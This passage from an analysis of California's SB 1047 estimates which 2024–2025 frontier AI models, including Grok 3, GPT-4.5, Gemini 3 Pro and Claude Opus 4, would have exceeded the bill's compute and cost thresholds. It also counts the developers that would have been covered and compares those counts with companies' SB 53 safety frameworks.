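| 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 20% utilisation | 1.5×10^26 | Yes |
| 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 5% utilisation | 3.8×10^25 | Yes |
| Half of 246 million H100-hours at 20% | 8.8×10^25 | Yes |
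| Half of 246 million H100-hours at 5% | 2.2×10^25 | **No** |

The 5% and 20% utilisation figures come from the main text of Denain and Wu's study, which gives them as the range for reinforcement learning. The appendix gives a lower range of 1–10%. At 1%, the training would fall short of the threshold under every assumption about chip-hours. To reach it, xAI would have needed utilisation of about 4% in the longer training run (90 days on 100,000 chips), or about 7% with half of the 246 million chip-hours.

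xAI's comparison with its earlier model helps a little. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the company said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If reinforcement learning for Grok 3 took only 1% as much compute as pre-training, the usual share for post-training before reasoning models, it used 3×10^24 operations (1% of 3×10^26), and ten times that is exactly the fine-tuning threshold. But xAI described the reinforcement learning for Grok 3 as unprecedented in scale, so the true share was probably higher. On balance, Grok 4 probably met the operations test, though with less certainty than it met the main compute trigger.

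The $10 million condition would not have been an obstacle. At $2 per GPU-hour, $10 million rents 200,000 H100s for 25 hours.

The main trigger would probably have covered Grok 4 whether or not xAI reused the base model, because the operations that shaped its weights would include Grok 3's pre-training. Even if only the new training counted and it fell short of 3×10^25 operations, Grok 4 would still have been a derivative of Grok 3, and xAI would have been responsible for it either way.

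The fine-tuning trigger would mainly have affected how much compliance work xAI had to repeat. xAI could have relied on the compliance statement it had already filed for Grok 3 if the model was a derivative, but would have had to file another if it was a new covered model. Because fine-tuning past the trigger counts as "initial training", xAI would also have had to complete the duties required before training before it started the reinforcement learning.

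### Training runs that began before 2025

The bill would almost certainly have taken effect on 1 January 2025, after OpenAI and xAI had begun training GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The table applies the enrolled bill's wording to each model. This is an inference, since the bill has no transitional rules and no court interpreted it.

| Model | Probable start of training | Release | Duties before training | Duties before release |
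|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | May 2024 | 27 February 2025 | Probably not | Yes |
| Grok 3 | Autumn 2024 | 17 February 2025 | Probably not | Yes |
| Grok 4, with a new base model | Late 2024 or 2025 | 9 July 2025 | Yes, if training began in 2025 | Yes |
| Grok 4, built on Grok 3's base model | 2025, for the reinforcement learning | 9 July 2025 | Probably, if it met the fine-tuning trigger | Yes |

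A developer had to meet the first group of duties, including the safety protocol, before training began. The law could not have required this of OpenAI for a run that began seven months before it took effect. Nor could it have required this of xAI for Grok 3, whose pre-training was already close to finished on 1 January.

The duties before release depended on a later act. In the State of California's text, the developer had to do four things before making a covered model available to the public:

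- Assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.
- Record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.
- Take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place.
- Take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to it.

Both companies released their models in February 2025, so applying these duties would not have punished them for anything they did before the law took effect. The bill defines a covered model by how it was trained and sets no earliest training date.

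A company might have argued that it was not a "developer", which the bill defines as a person who "performs the initial training of a covered model", because no covered models existed in law until 2025. This reading would have exempted every model trained before then, however long it stayed on the market. A court would probably have rejected it, since the bill provides that it "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes".

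The same duties also applied before most internal uses of a covered model. If OpenAI was already using GPT-4.5 for other work in late 2024, the bill could not have required an assessment before that use began, but it could still have required one before the public release.

SB 1047 would have required a developer to send the Attorney General a signed compliance statement within 30 days of a model's first public use. The deadline would have been 19 March 2025 for Grok 3, counting from the day xAI unveiled it, and 29 March for GPT-4.5. The statement would have had to assess the risk that following the safety protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harms, and describe how the signing officer had checked compliance. A company with no protocol could not have completed it properly, so OpenAI and xAI would have had a strong practical reason to write one, even if the duty to have one before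 training did not apply to them.

The duty to publish the protocol was among the duties before training, so a company could have argued that it did not apply to GPT-4.5 or Grok 3. The yearly outside audits from 2026 applied to any developer of a covered model, regardless of when training began, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. For these two models, the audit reports might have been the first documents under the bill that the public was certain to see.

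## 2025 models that stayed below the line or cannot be placed

Besides Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, SB 1047 would probably have covered one other 2025 model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could have been above or below the compute threshold, as could several models with no published compute estimate. GPT-5 was probably below it, as was every 2025 model that the public could download.

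Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations is again the best starting point, but it ends in mid-2025. Epoch reviewed all recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware for very large training runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It checked other developers, including Anthropic, more briefly. For models released later in the year, the evidence is mostly remarks by developers and analysts.

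### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It is one of the few models whose developer has commented on the 10^26 figure. *A new generation of AIs*, an article published in the newsletter One Useful Thing on the day of the release, originally grouped the model with Grok 3 among those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic then told the author that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

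Epoch AI estimates from the remark about cost that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4×10^25 operations, with a range of 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26. The top of that range is hard to reconcile with the remark, because at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations would cost $70 million even in 8-bit arithmetic, and $140 million in 16-bit. Together with Anthropic's direct statement, this makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of the clearest cases of a closed model that stayed below the line.

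Claude Sonnet 4 followed in May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5×10^25 operations, but labels the figure speculative and gives only one reason for it, that Anthropic may have scaled the model up from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The true figure would have to be at least twice the estimate to reach the compute trigger. An estimate this rough could easily be off by that much, but nothing public suggests it is, so Sonnet 4 was probably not covered.

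### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on the same day as Sonnet 4. Epoch AI estimates that training Opus 4 took between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 operations, with a central figure of 1.5×10^26. It bases this mainly on Opus being Anthropic's line of larger models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took 1–4×10^25 operations, so Opus 4 almost certainly took more, and it could have been on the scale of GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Epoch had no chip count, training time or parameter count to check the estimate against.

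The table tests both triggers across the range, using H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation.

| Operations | Over 10^26? | Cost in 16-bit | Cost in 8-bit | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^25 | No | $70 million | $35 million | No |
| 1.2×10^26 | Yes | $169 million | $84 million | Only if trained in 16-bit |
| 1.5×10^26 | Yes | $211 million | $105 million | Yes |
| 2×10^26 | Yes | $281 million | $140 million | Yes |

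The cost trigger matters only for 8-bit training runs between 10^26 and about 1.4×10^26 operations, and even there, whether a run meets it depends on utilisation. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) gives 30% as a good rule of thumb for training on Nvidia chips. At that rate, the 8-bit run in the second row would cost $112 million, and SB 1047 would have covered the model.

So whether Opus 4 would have been covered depends almost entirely on its operation count. On a logarithmic scale, 10^26 is exactly in the middle of Epoch AI's range, which would make the odds of crossing the line about even. Epoch's central figure is above 10^26, and Anthropic had said in February that its future models would be much bigger. Opus 4 would have needed about three times the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to cross the line, which fits that description, but Anthropic did not say which models it meant. The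 odds may be slightly better than even, which is not enough to classify the model.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without disclosing its training compute. Epoch AI thinks it probably used less than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier numbered generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch infers this mostly from OpenAI's situation. Reinforcement learning for reasoning had become a cheaper way to improve a model than more pre-training, but it required a lot of specially prepared data and many experiments, which take longer and cost more on a large model. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI probably put as much of the new training as it could into a model smaller than GPT-4.5.

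The bill might still have covered GPT-5. GPT-4.5 used about 2.6×10^26 operations, on the middle estimate from its hardware, so a model with half its compute would still be over the compute threshold. Whether GPT-5 was over it depends on how much smaller it was than GPT-4.5 and how much compute its post-training added.

Patel and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pre-training run for a broadly deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o. If they are right, GPT-5 started from GPT-4o's base model or one of roughly the same scale. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o between 10^25 and 5×10^25 operations, and estimates 3.8×10^25 from test scores. The next table shows how much post-training would have put GPT-5 past the trigger.

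| Pre-training | Post-training needed to reach 10^26 | Ratio to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 2×10^25 | 8×10^25 | 4.0 |
| 3.8×10^25 | 6.2×10^25 | 1.6 |
| 5×10^25 | 5×10^25 | 1.0 |
| 7×10^25 | 3×10^25 | 0.4 |

A month after GPT-5's release, Epoch AI wrote that tripling post-training compute would "soon" be like tripling a model's whole compute budget. This implies that post-training did not yet make up most of the total. If GPT-5's post-training used no more compute than its pre-training, and pre-training used 3.8×10^25 operations, the total was at most 7.6×10^25. If pre-training instead used the amount at the top of the range for GPT-4o, the total could only just reach 10^26.

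GPT-5 was therefore probably not covered, but Patel and colleagues give no evidence for their remark about OpenAI's pre-training, and a new base model somewhat larger than GPT-4o would need much less post-training to cross the threshold. A month before GPT-5's release, xAI had said it was running reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training for Grok 4, and OpenAI may have done the same for GPT-5.

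OpenAI had enough chips to train a model above the line of 10^26 operations. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the company had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 33,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation, or 7% of that stock. A run of 10^27 would have used about half the stock for three months, which Josh You thought would have been irresponsible.

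The most natural reading of the bill excludes GPT-4.5's training and OpenAI's experiments from GPT-5's compute total, but counting either could change the result. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to generate training data for GPT-5, counting GPT-4.5's own training would put GPT-5 over the threshold. Counting the compute used for experiments would also put it over. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute at about $9 billion for 2025, and a fiftieth of that would buy more than 10^26 operations at $2 per H100-hour.

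GPT-5.1 came out in November, before Patel and colleagues published their remark, so the same reasoning applies to it.

### o3 and GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI lists both as above 10^25 operations but gives no figure for either. Epoch does not infer the compute of reasoning models from test scores, so for o3 it assumed only that OpenAI had built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. It included GPT-4.1 because the model performed better than GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then.

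GPT-4.1's better performance is poor evidence that it used more compute than GPT-4.5, since a developer can also improve a model with better data or post-training. Before o3's release, the newsletter One Useful Thing suggested from the model's performance that it belonged with the 10^26 models. The newsletter also drew that conclusion about Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had to withdraw it.

Epoch AI later listed o3 among the leading models that used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or less than 6.3×10^25 operations by its own estimate for GPT-4. There is no comparable statement about GPT-4.1, but the remark by Patel and colleagues suggests that it too did not come from a new full-scale pre-training run. Both models were probably below the compute trigger.

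### Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The evidence on Google's models of early 2025 gives little more than a minimum for their training compute. Epoch AI used test scores to estimate that training the earlier Gemini 1.5 Pro took 1.6×10^25 operations. Gemini 2.0 Pro performed at least as well, and Google probably built Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, on a base model at least as capable as 1.5 Pro. Since Google also had plenty of hardware, the researchers concluded that both newer models probably exceeded 10^25 operations, which is only a tenth of SB 1047's threshold.

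Google could have trained far larger models. In December 2024 it announced that it had trained Gemini 2.0 on its TPU v6e chips, and that it could connect more than 100,000 of them in one network. The chip has a peak speed of about 918 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, close to the H100's. At 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 7.8 million seconds × 918 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2.9×10^26

Running a network of that size for 90 days would have produced nearly three times the threshold, and about 35,000 chips could have reached it in the same time. But Google has not disclosed how many chips it used for either model, or for how long, and it also needed chips for its other products and experiments. Public evidence is therefore consistent with anything from about 10^25 to 3×10^26 operations, so neither model can be placed above or below the threshold.

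### Gemini 3 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page lists a score of 153 on an index that combines many benchmarks, the highest of any model tracked at the time, but has no figure for training compute. Several other sources suggest it is much larger than its predecessors.

The most useful evidence about Gemini 3 Pro's training compute is a remark by Demis Hassabis, who led Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. According to *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), Hassabis said that a new major version number indicates scaling by an order of magnitude, while a minor one indicates more reinforcement learning. If Google's previous generation used more than 10^25 operations, as Epoch AI believes, a tenfold increase would put Gemini 3 Pro above 10^26.

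This is a second-hand paraphrase, and Hassabis was probably describing a rough target rather than an exact multiple. Two tenfold steps from Gemini 1.5 Pro's 1.6×10^25 operations would put Gemini 3 Pro at 1.6×10^27, but Josh You did not expect a new run of even 10^27 until 2027, according to Transformer. Gemini 3 Pro could fall well short of 1.6×10^27 and still be over the trigger.

Kellogg also cites Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind, who attributed Gemini 3's gains to better pre-training and post-training. That could mean more compute, better methods or both. The investment firm Bridgewater says, without explaining how it knows, that Gemini 3 is the first released model to make effective use of significantly more pre-training compute than GPT-4o. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, Gemini 3 would have needed at least 2.6 times as much compute to reach 10^26.

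The testing company Artificial Analysis inferred that Gemini 3 Pro is a very large model, Kellogg reports. The company had found that larger open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) tend to score higher on accuracy in one of its tests, and Gemini 3 Pro scored very high. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* says that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 probably have several trillion parameters each.

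The total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model is a weak guide to its training compute. If Gemini 3 Pro had three trillion parameters, with an eighth of them active, it would reach 10^26 operations after training on 44 trillion tokens. With only one in 32 active, it would need 178 trillion tokens, more than most developers are known to have used.

If Gemini 3 took more than 10^26 operations to train, the $100 million cost threshold would probably not have exempted it. Patel and colleagues report that Google trained the model entirely on TPUs. On TPU v6e chips at 40% utilisation, a run of 2×10^26 operations would take about 151 million chip-hours and cost more than $100 million at any price above $0.66 per chip-hour. That is about a third of the usual contract price for an H100, which is only slightly faster. A run barely above 10^26 operations would pass $100 million only at prices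 above $1.32, so a low enough market price for TPUs could have exempted it.

Gemini 3 Pro was probably a covered model, though this is less certain than for GPT-4.5, for which an estimate of the hardware exists. A modest increase in computation over the largest models of 2024 was enough to cross the line, Google had far more hardware than that required, and people inside and outside the company describe an increase in scale. But none of these sources gives an operation count, and some may be repeating one another.

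Epoch AI's 2026 summary of its findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. That is not evidence that Gemini 3 Pro used less compute, because a model with no compute estimate cannot be ranked.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, has no published estimate either. Patel and colleagues say that Anthropic trained it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on several types of hardware, including Google's TPUs. That makes an outside estimate harder, because the chips differ in speed and price. The same article describes Anthropic's order for up to a million TPUs, but most of those chips were for later use, so the order is little help in making an estimate for Opus 4.5.

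A legal statement by Anthropic is more informative. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), developers of models above that threshold must publish a safety framework if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a framework to comply with it and described itself as one of the frontier developers that should be transparent.

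Anthropic therefore seems to have accepted that at least one of its models was over 10^26 operations, or soon would be, but it did not name the model. Under California's definition, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a frontier model, so Anthropic may have had an unreleased one in mind. It may also have published the framework as a precaution. SB 53 explicitly counts reinforcement learning, too, so a model could exceed its threshold but fall outside a narrow reading of SB 1047.

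Still, the statement makes it more likely that some Anthropic model of 2025 crossed the line. Among the released models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4 are the obvious candidates. Opus 4.5 would more likely than not have been covered, but without an operation count or a chip count, it is safer to leave it among the models that cannot be placed. Sonnet 4.5 cannot be placed either, and there is less reason to suspect that it crossed.

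OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) announced the model on 11 December. GPT-5.2 came out too late for Patel and colleagues' remark about OpenAI's pre-training to apply, so OpenAI may have used a new and larger base model. In a statement quoted by Wccftech, the company said that H100, H200 and GB200 chips support its large-scale training. The GB200 contains Blackwell chips, and 20,000 of these would reach 10^26 operations in about 64 days at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. OpenAI did not say how many Blackwell chips it used for GPT-5.2, or whether it used them for pre-training.

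### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still training the model. It gave 288 billion active parameters and a data set of about 30 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2×10^25

Epoch AI lists the same figure and calls it preliminary. To reach 10^26 operations, Meta would have had to train Behemoth on about 58 trillion tokens, or add almost as much post-training as pre-training. A later Epoch AI article says the model used more than three times GPT-4's compute, or over 6.3×10^25 operations. This differs from the listed figure but is also below the threshold.

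Meta had not released Behemoth by the end of 2025. SB 1047 would have applied to unreleased models too, but Behemoth was probably too small to be covered. Training it with 5.2×10^25 operations would also have cost only about $73 million in 16-bit arithmetic at $2 per H100-hour, and half that in 8-bit.

Counting Behemoth's compute towards the smaller Llama 4 models that learned from it would not put them over the line. Llama 4 Scout used about 4×10^24 operations, and adding all of Behemoth's brings the total to about 5.6×10^25.

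### DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and other open-weight models

Most developers of open-weight models publish enough to apply the formula. The figures below are for pre-training.

| Model | Developer and date | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8×10^25 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10^24 | 3.3% |
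| Llama 4 Scout | Meta, April 2025 | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1×10^24 | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba, April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8×10^24 | 4.8% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0×10^24 | 3.0% |

These results would hold even if the estimates were far off. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active for each token, so Moonshot would have needed to train it on about 520 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

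DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has the same base as DeepSeek-V3, so Epoch AI counts the two as one model. If reinforcement learning added a fifth to R1's training compute, as it did for R1-Zero, the total would still be only about 4×10^24 operations. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3 on Nvidia's H800. Even if the chips had run at their full 8-bit speed the whole time, they would have performed only about 2×10^25 operations. At $2 per GPU-hour, the cost is about $5.6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold.

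Alibaba's largest Qwen model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, is closed, so it is harder to check. Alibaba reported that it has more than a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but not how many parameters are active. The model would have needed about 460 billion active parameters to reach 10^26 operations. If the same proportion of its parameters is active as in Qwen3-235B-A22B, it has about 94 billion active parameters, and its pre-training took about 2×10^25 operations.

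Huawei's Pangu Ultra, at 1.1×10^25 operations, is the largest Chinese model from 2025 on Epoch AI's list. Judging by Denain and Wu's spending figures, MiniMax and Z.ai probably bought too little research compute in a year for even one training run of 10^26 operations. ByteDance had more hardware and discloses less, so it is the Chinese developer most likely to have trained a larger model unnoticed. However, no estimate puts any of its models near the threshold.

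No open-weight model released in 2024 or 2025 appears to have crossed the line. Among these models, Llama 3.1 405B has the highest known training compute, followed by Grok-2, at 3.0×10^25 operations, whose weights xAI released in August 2025. OpenAI's main open-weight release that year, gpt-oss-120b, took about 2.1 million H100-hours to train, which at full 16-bit speed would be less than 10^25 operations. The models that crossed the line, or may have, were all closed at release.

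### Video generators and other kinds of model

Google's video generator Veo 3, released in May 2025, cannot be placed. Epoch AI believes its training used more than 10^25 operations, but nothing published sets an upper limit. Epoch thinks two Chinese video generators, Kling and Seedance, probably used fewer than 10^25, though it could not rule out a higher total.

They found no image-generation, audio, biology or game-playing model above 10^25 operations. Stable Diffusion 3, a leading image model of 2024, used less than 10^23, which is less than a thousandth of SB 1047's threshold.

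### Classification of the 2025 models

This table assumes that post-training counts towards the total, while experiments, synthetic data and the training of teacher models do not.

| Model | Operations | Status under SB 1047 | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | About 3×10^26 to 4.6×10^26 | Very probably covered | Length of the training run |
| Grok 4 | About 2×10^26 to 5×10^26 | Very probably covered | Utilisation in reinforcement learning |
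| GPT-4.5 | About 1.2×10^26 to 5.6×10^26 | Very probably covered | Lower estimate from test scores |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No estimate | Probably covered | Evidence is indirect |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No estimate | Cannot be placed, leans covered | Anthropic's SB 53 statement names no model |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5×10^25 to 2×10^26 | Cannot be placed | Threshold is in the middle of the range |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No estimate | Cannot be placed | No chip or data figures |
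| GPT-5.2 | No estimate | Cannot be placed | Possible new base model |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro | Above 10^25 | Cannot be placed | Google had enough chips to cross |
| Veo 3 | Above 10^25 | Cannot be placed | No upper limit |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | Probably below 10^26 | Probably not covered | Size of base model and amount of post-training |
| o3 | Below about 6.3×10^25 | Probably not covered | Limit depends on the GPT-4 estimate |
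| GPT-4.1 | Above 10^25 | Probably not covered | Little evidence about its base model |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | About 5×10^25 | Probably not covered | Estimate is speculative |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | About 5.2×10^25 | Probably not covered | Training was unfinished |
| Qwen3-Max | About 2×10^25 | Probably not covered | Active parameters undisclosed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 3.4×10^25 | Almost certainly not covered | Anthropic gave no exact figure |
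| DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B | 3×10^24 to 5×10^24 | Almost certainly not covered | Reported token counts would have to be far too low |

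## How many developers and models would have been covered

Judging by released models, SB 1047 would have covered no developers at the end of 2024 and probably two, xAI and OpenAI, in mid-2025. By the end of 2025, it would have covered three or four, with Google the likely third and Anthropic the possible fourth.

### The count at three dates

The table shows running totals based on the assessment of each model. The low figures include only models that very probably met both triggers, and the central figures add Gemini 3 Pro, which probably did. The high figures also include every model whose status is unclear, among them two video generators from December 2024, OpenAI's Sora Turbo and Google's Veo 2.

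| Date | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | No developers, no models | No developers, no models | 2 developers (OpenAI, Google), 2 models |
| 30 June 2025 | 2 developers (xAI, OpenAI), 2 models | 2 developers (xAI, OpenAI), 2 models | 4 developers (xAI, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic), 8 models |
| End of 2025 | 2 developers (xAI, OpenAI), 3 models | 3 developers (xAI, OpenAI, Google), 4 models | 4 developers (xAI, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic), 13 models |

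The number of developers is much less uncertain than the number of models, because the same four companies made all the models in the high column. Anthropic, for example, had three candidates by the end of 2025 (Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5), and any one of them would have made the company a covered developer.

For the same reason, the central figures for 2025 may be slightly low. Suppose that xAI and OpenAI had covered models by the end of the year, and that there is a 75% chance Google did and a 60% chance Anthropic did. Both percentages are rough judgements. If the two chances are independent, there is a 45% chance of four developers, a 45% chance of three and a 10% chance of only two. There is also a small chance that GPT-4.5 stayed below the compute trigger, which would reduce the low figures for 2025 to one developer.

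Even the high figures could omit a covered developer, most likely ByteDance or Meta, although nothing public suggests that either company trained a model above the compute threshold.

These totals count released models, but a company would have become a developer by training a covered model, even if it hadn't released the model. By that definition, there were probably two developers at the end of 2024, because OpenAI and xAI had already done most of the pre-training for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Neither would have had any duties yet, because the bill would have taken effect on January 1, 2025. The last row also leaves out any company that was training its first covered model at the end of 2025.

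### Who counts as a developer

SB 1047 would have applied to any "person" who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one past the fine-tuning threshold. This included individuals, companies, associations and any other "nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The bill set no minimum revenue or number of employees, so xAI, which was less than two years old when it released Grok 3, would have had the same duties as Google.

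SB 1047 would have treated private companies with federal contracts as developers, but not government laboratories. The bill's safety duties would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a company's federal contract.

The phrase "acting in concert" might also have closed part of the gap when two companies share a model's training and neither does enough to be a developer. If they planned the work together, the Attorney General could have argued that they were a single person. That argument would have failed against a company that simply downloaded another company's base model and trained it further.

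#### Foreign companies

The definition of a developer doesn't depend on where a company is based or trains its models, so a Chinese or French company would have been a developer on the same terms as OpenAI. Enforcing the bill against a foreign company would have been harder, because the Attorney General would have needed a court with authority over the company. Such a court would have been easier to find if the company sold its model in California.

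Kumar and Manning (2025) point out in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that neither the EU nor the US government would apply its rules to a model trained and offered only in another jurisdiction, such as China. California would probably have had to accept the same limit.

The question does not affect the count for 2024 and 2025, because all four companies in the table are American. Epoch AI's highest estimate of training compute for a Chinese model is about a third of the bill's compute trigger.

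#### Large fine-tuners

Outside companies probably would not have become developers under the bill by fine-tuning someone else's model. Fine-tuning counts only if the original model is already covered, and the developers of the models that crossed or may have crossed the threshold kept the weights private at release, so an outsider would have needed the developer's cooperation to fine-tune them.

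The minimum amount of training required, 3×10^25 operations, was also very large. It is almost 80% of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and would cost about $42 million on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, at 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

Some descriptions of the bill made this threshold sound lower than it was. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that anyone who spent $10 million or more on fine-tuning would be responsible for the result. At the prices above, $10 million buys about 7×10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the minimum. A company that spent $20 million would therefore have met the cost condition but not the compute minimum, so it would not have become a developer.

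#### Cloud companies, auditors and contractors

SB 1047 would also have applied to computing providers and auditors, whereas SB 53 applies only to developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The bill set a minimum speed of 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. Reaching it takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or about 51,000 in 8-bit, and the bill did not specify which format. A cluster's operator would have had to identify any customer that used enough computing to train a covered model and assess that customer's plans. Fines would have started at up to $50,000 for a first violation.

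Few companies rent out clusters of that size. Microsoft would probably have qualified, since OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-4.5 largely at a Microsoft data centre with 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

Smaller companies could have had duties under SB 1047 without training any model themselves. The bill would not have allowed a developer's contractors and subcontractors to stop employees from reporting safety concerns to the state, or to retaliate against those who did. This rule might have applied to a small company that did contract work for OpenAI.

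### What supporters and opponents said in 2024

Supporters said the bill would affect only a few very large companies. According to thezvi's guide, it applied only to those who spent $100 million on computing to train a model, spent $10 million fine-tuning such a model, or rented out a very large cluster. Opponents said the bill would also burden start-ups and open-source developers. Meta lobbied against it, arguing that its requirements were overly broad and could hinder innovation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Meta objected especially to risk assessments before release and to licensing, although the enrolled text did not require a licence.

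The supporters were right about direct coverage in 2024 and 2025. Even the high estimate includes only four developers, and none of them would have been covered because of an open-weight model.

SB 1047 would have covered developers based on the size of a training run, whatever the size of the company. A start-up that raised enough money for one very large run would have been covered, while a much larger company that spread the same money over many smaller models would not.

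Michigan's H.B. 4668 shows how a test based on total spending could cover more companies. According to CSIS, the bill covers developers that spend more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on developing models over 12 months. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more than $100 million on research computing in a year, so they might meet the second condition if all of that spending counts. However, neither appears to have come near SB 1047's compute threshold.

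The opponents' argument was stronger against the early drafts, which included a provision on models with similar performance, because a start-up could have built such a model cheaply as training became more efficient.

### Effects on companies that build on covered models

Most start-ups build products on other companies' models instead of training large models themselves. Under SB 1047, a start-up would have had no duties as a developer if it used GPT-4.5 through OpenAI's paid service or fine-tuned a covered model with less than 3×10^25 operations.

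OpenAI could still have passed on some of the burden by charging more, restricting access or delaying a release. But it could not have shifted its liability to customers through its terms of service, because the bill would have voided such terms.

Open-source developers had more reason to worry. The bill would have required the developer of a covered model to take reasonable care to prevent modified versions from causing critical harm. A company that lets anyone download its model has little control over what people do with it, so it might have decided not to release the weights. Researchers and start-ups that the bill did not regulate would then have lost access to the model.

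The bill limited this problem in one respect by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. Meta would therefore not have needed a way to switch off models running on other people's computers.

No open-weight covered model appears to have existed through 2025, so nobody was building on one. The bill could still have affected later releases. A successor to Llama 3.1 405B trained with 2.7 times as much compute would have exceeded the compute trigger, and Meta might have kept it private or made it smaller to avoid the bill. A count of models released without SB 1047 in force can't show what companies would have done under it.

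### What companies' SB 53 documents show

SB 53 offers a partial check on these counts because it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It applies to "frontier developers", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as those that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. Since 1 January 2026, all frontier developers have had to publish transparency reports about their models, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

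At least five large AI companies published or updated frameworks around the time the law took effect or in the following months:

| Company | Date of framework | Connection to SB 53 | Status under SB 1047 at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 30 December 2025 | States that it complies with the law | Very probably covered |
| Anthropic | Shortly before 1 January 2026 | Published to comply with the law | Unclear |
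| OpenAI | 28 May 2026 | States that this is its framework under the law | Very probably covered |
| Google DeepMind | By July 2026 | Timing | Probably covered |
| Meta | By July 2026 | Timing | Probably not covered |

xAI (2025) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* both refer to SB 53 by its formal name, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The evidence for Google DeepMind and Meta is weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports only that all five companies published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

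The documents are evidence that xAI and OpenAI had models above 10^26 operations, and they make it more likely that Anthropic did. They aren't proof, because a company may publish a framework for other reasons. OpenAI (2026) also wrote its document for the EU's code of practice, and the EU's threshold is ten times lower. Many companies had also published safety policies before any law required them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve developers with such policies. They include Magic and Naver, neither of which is known to have trained a model near 10^26 operations.

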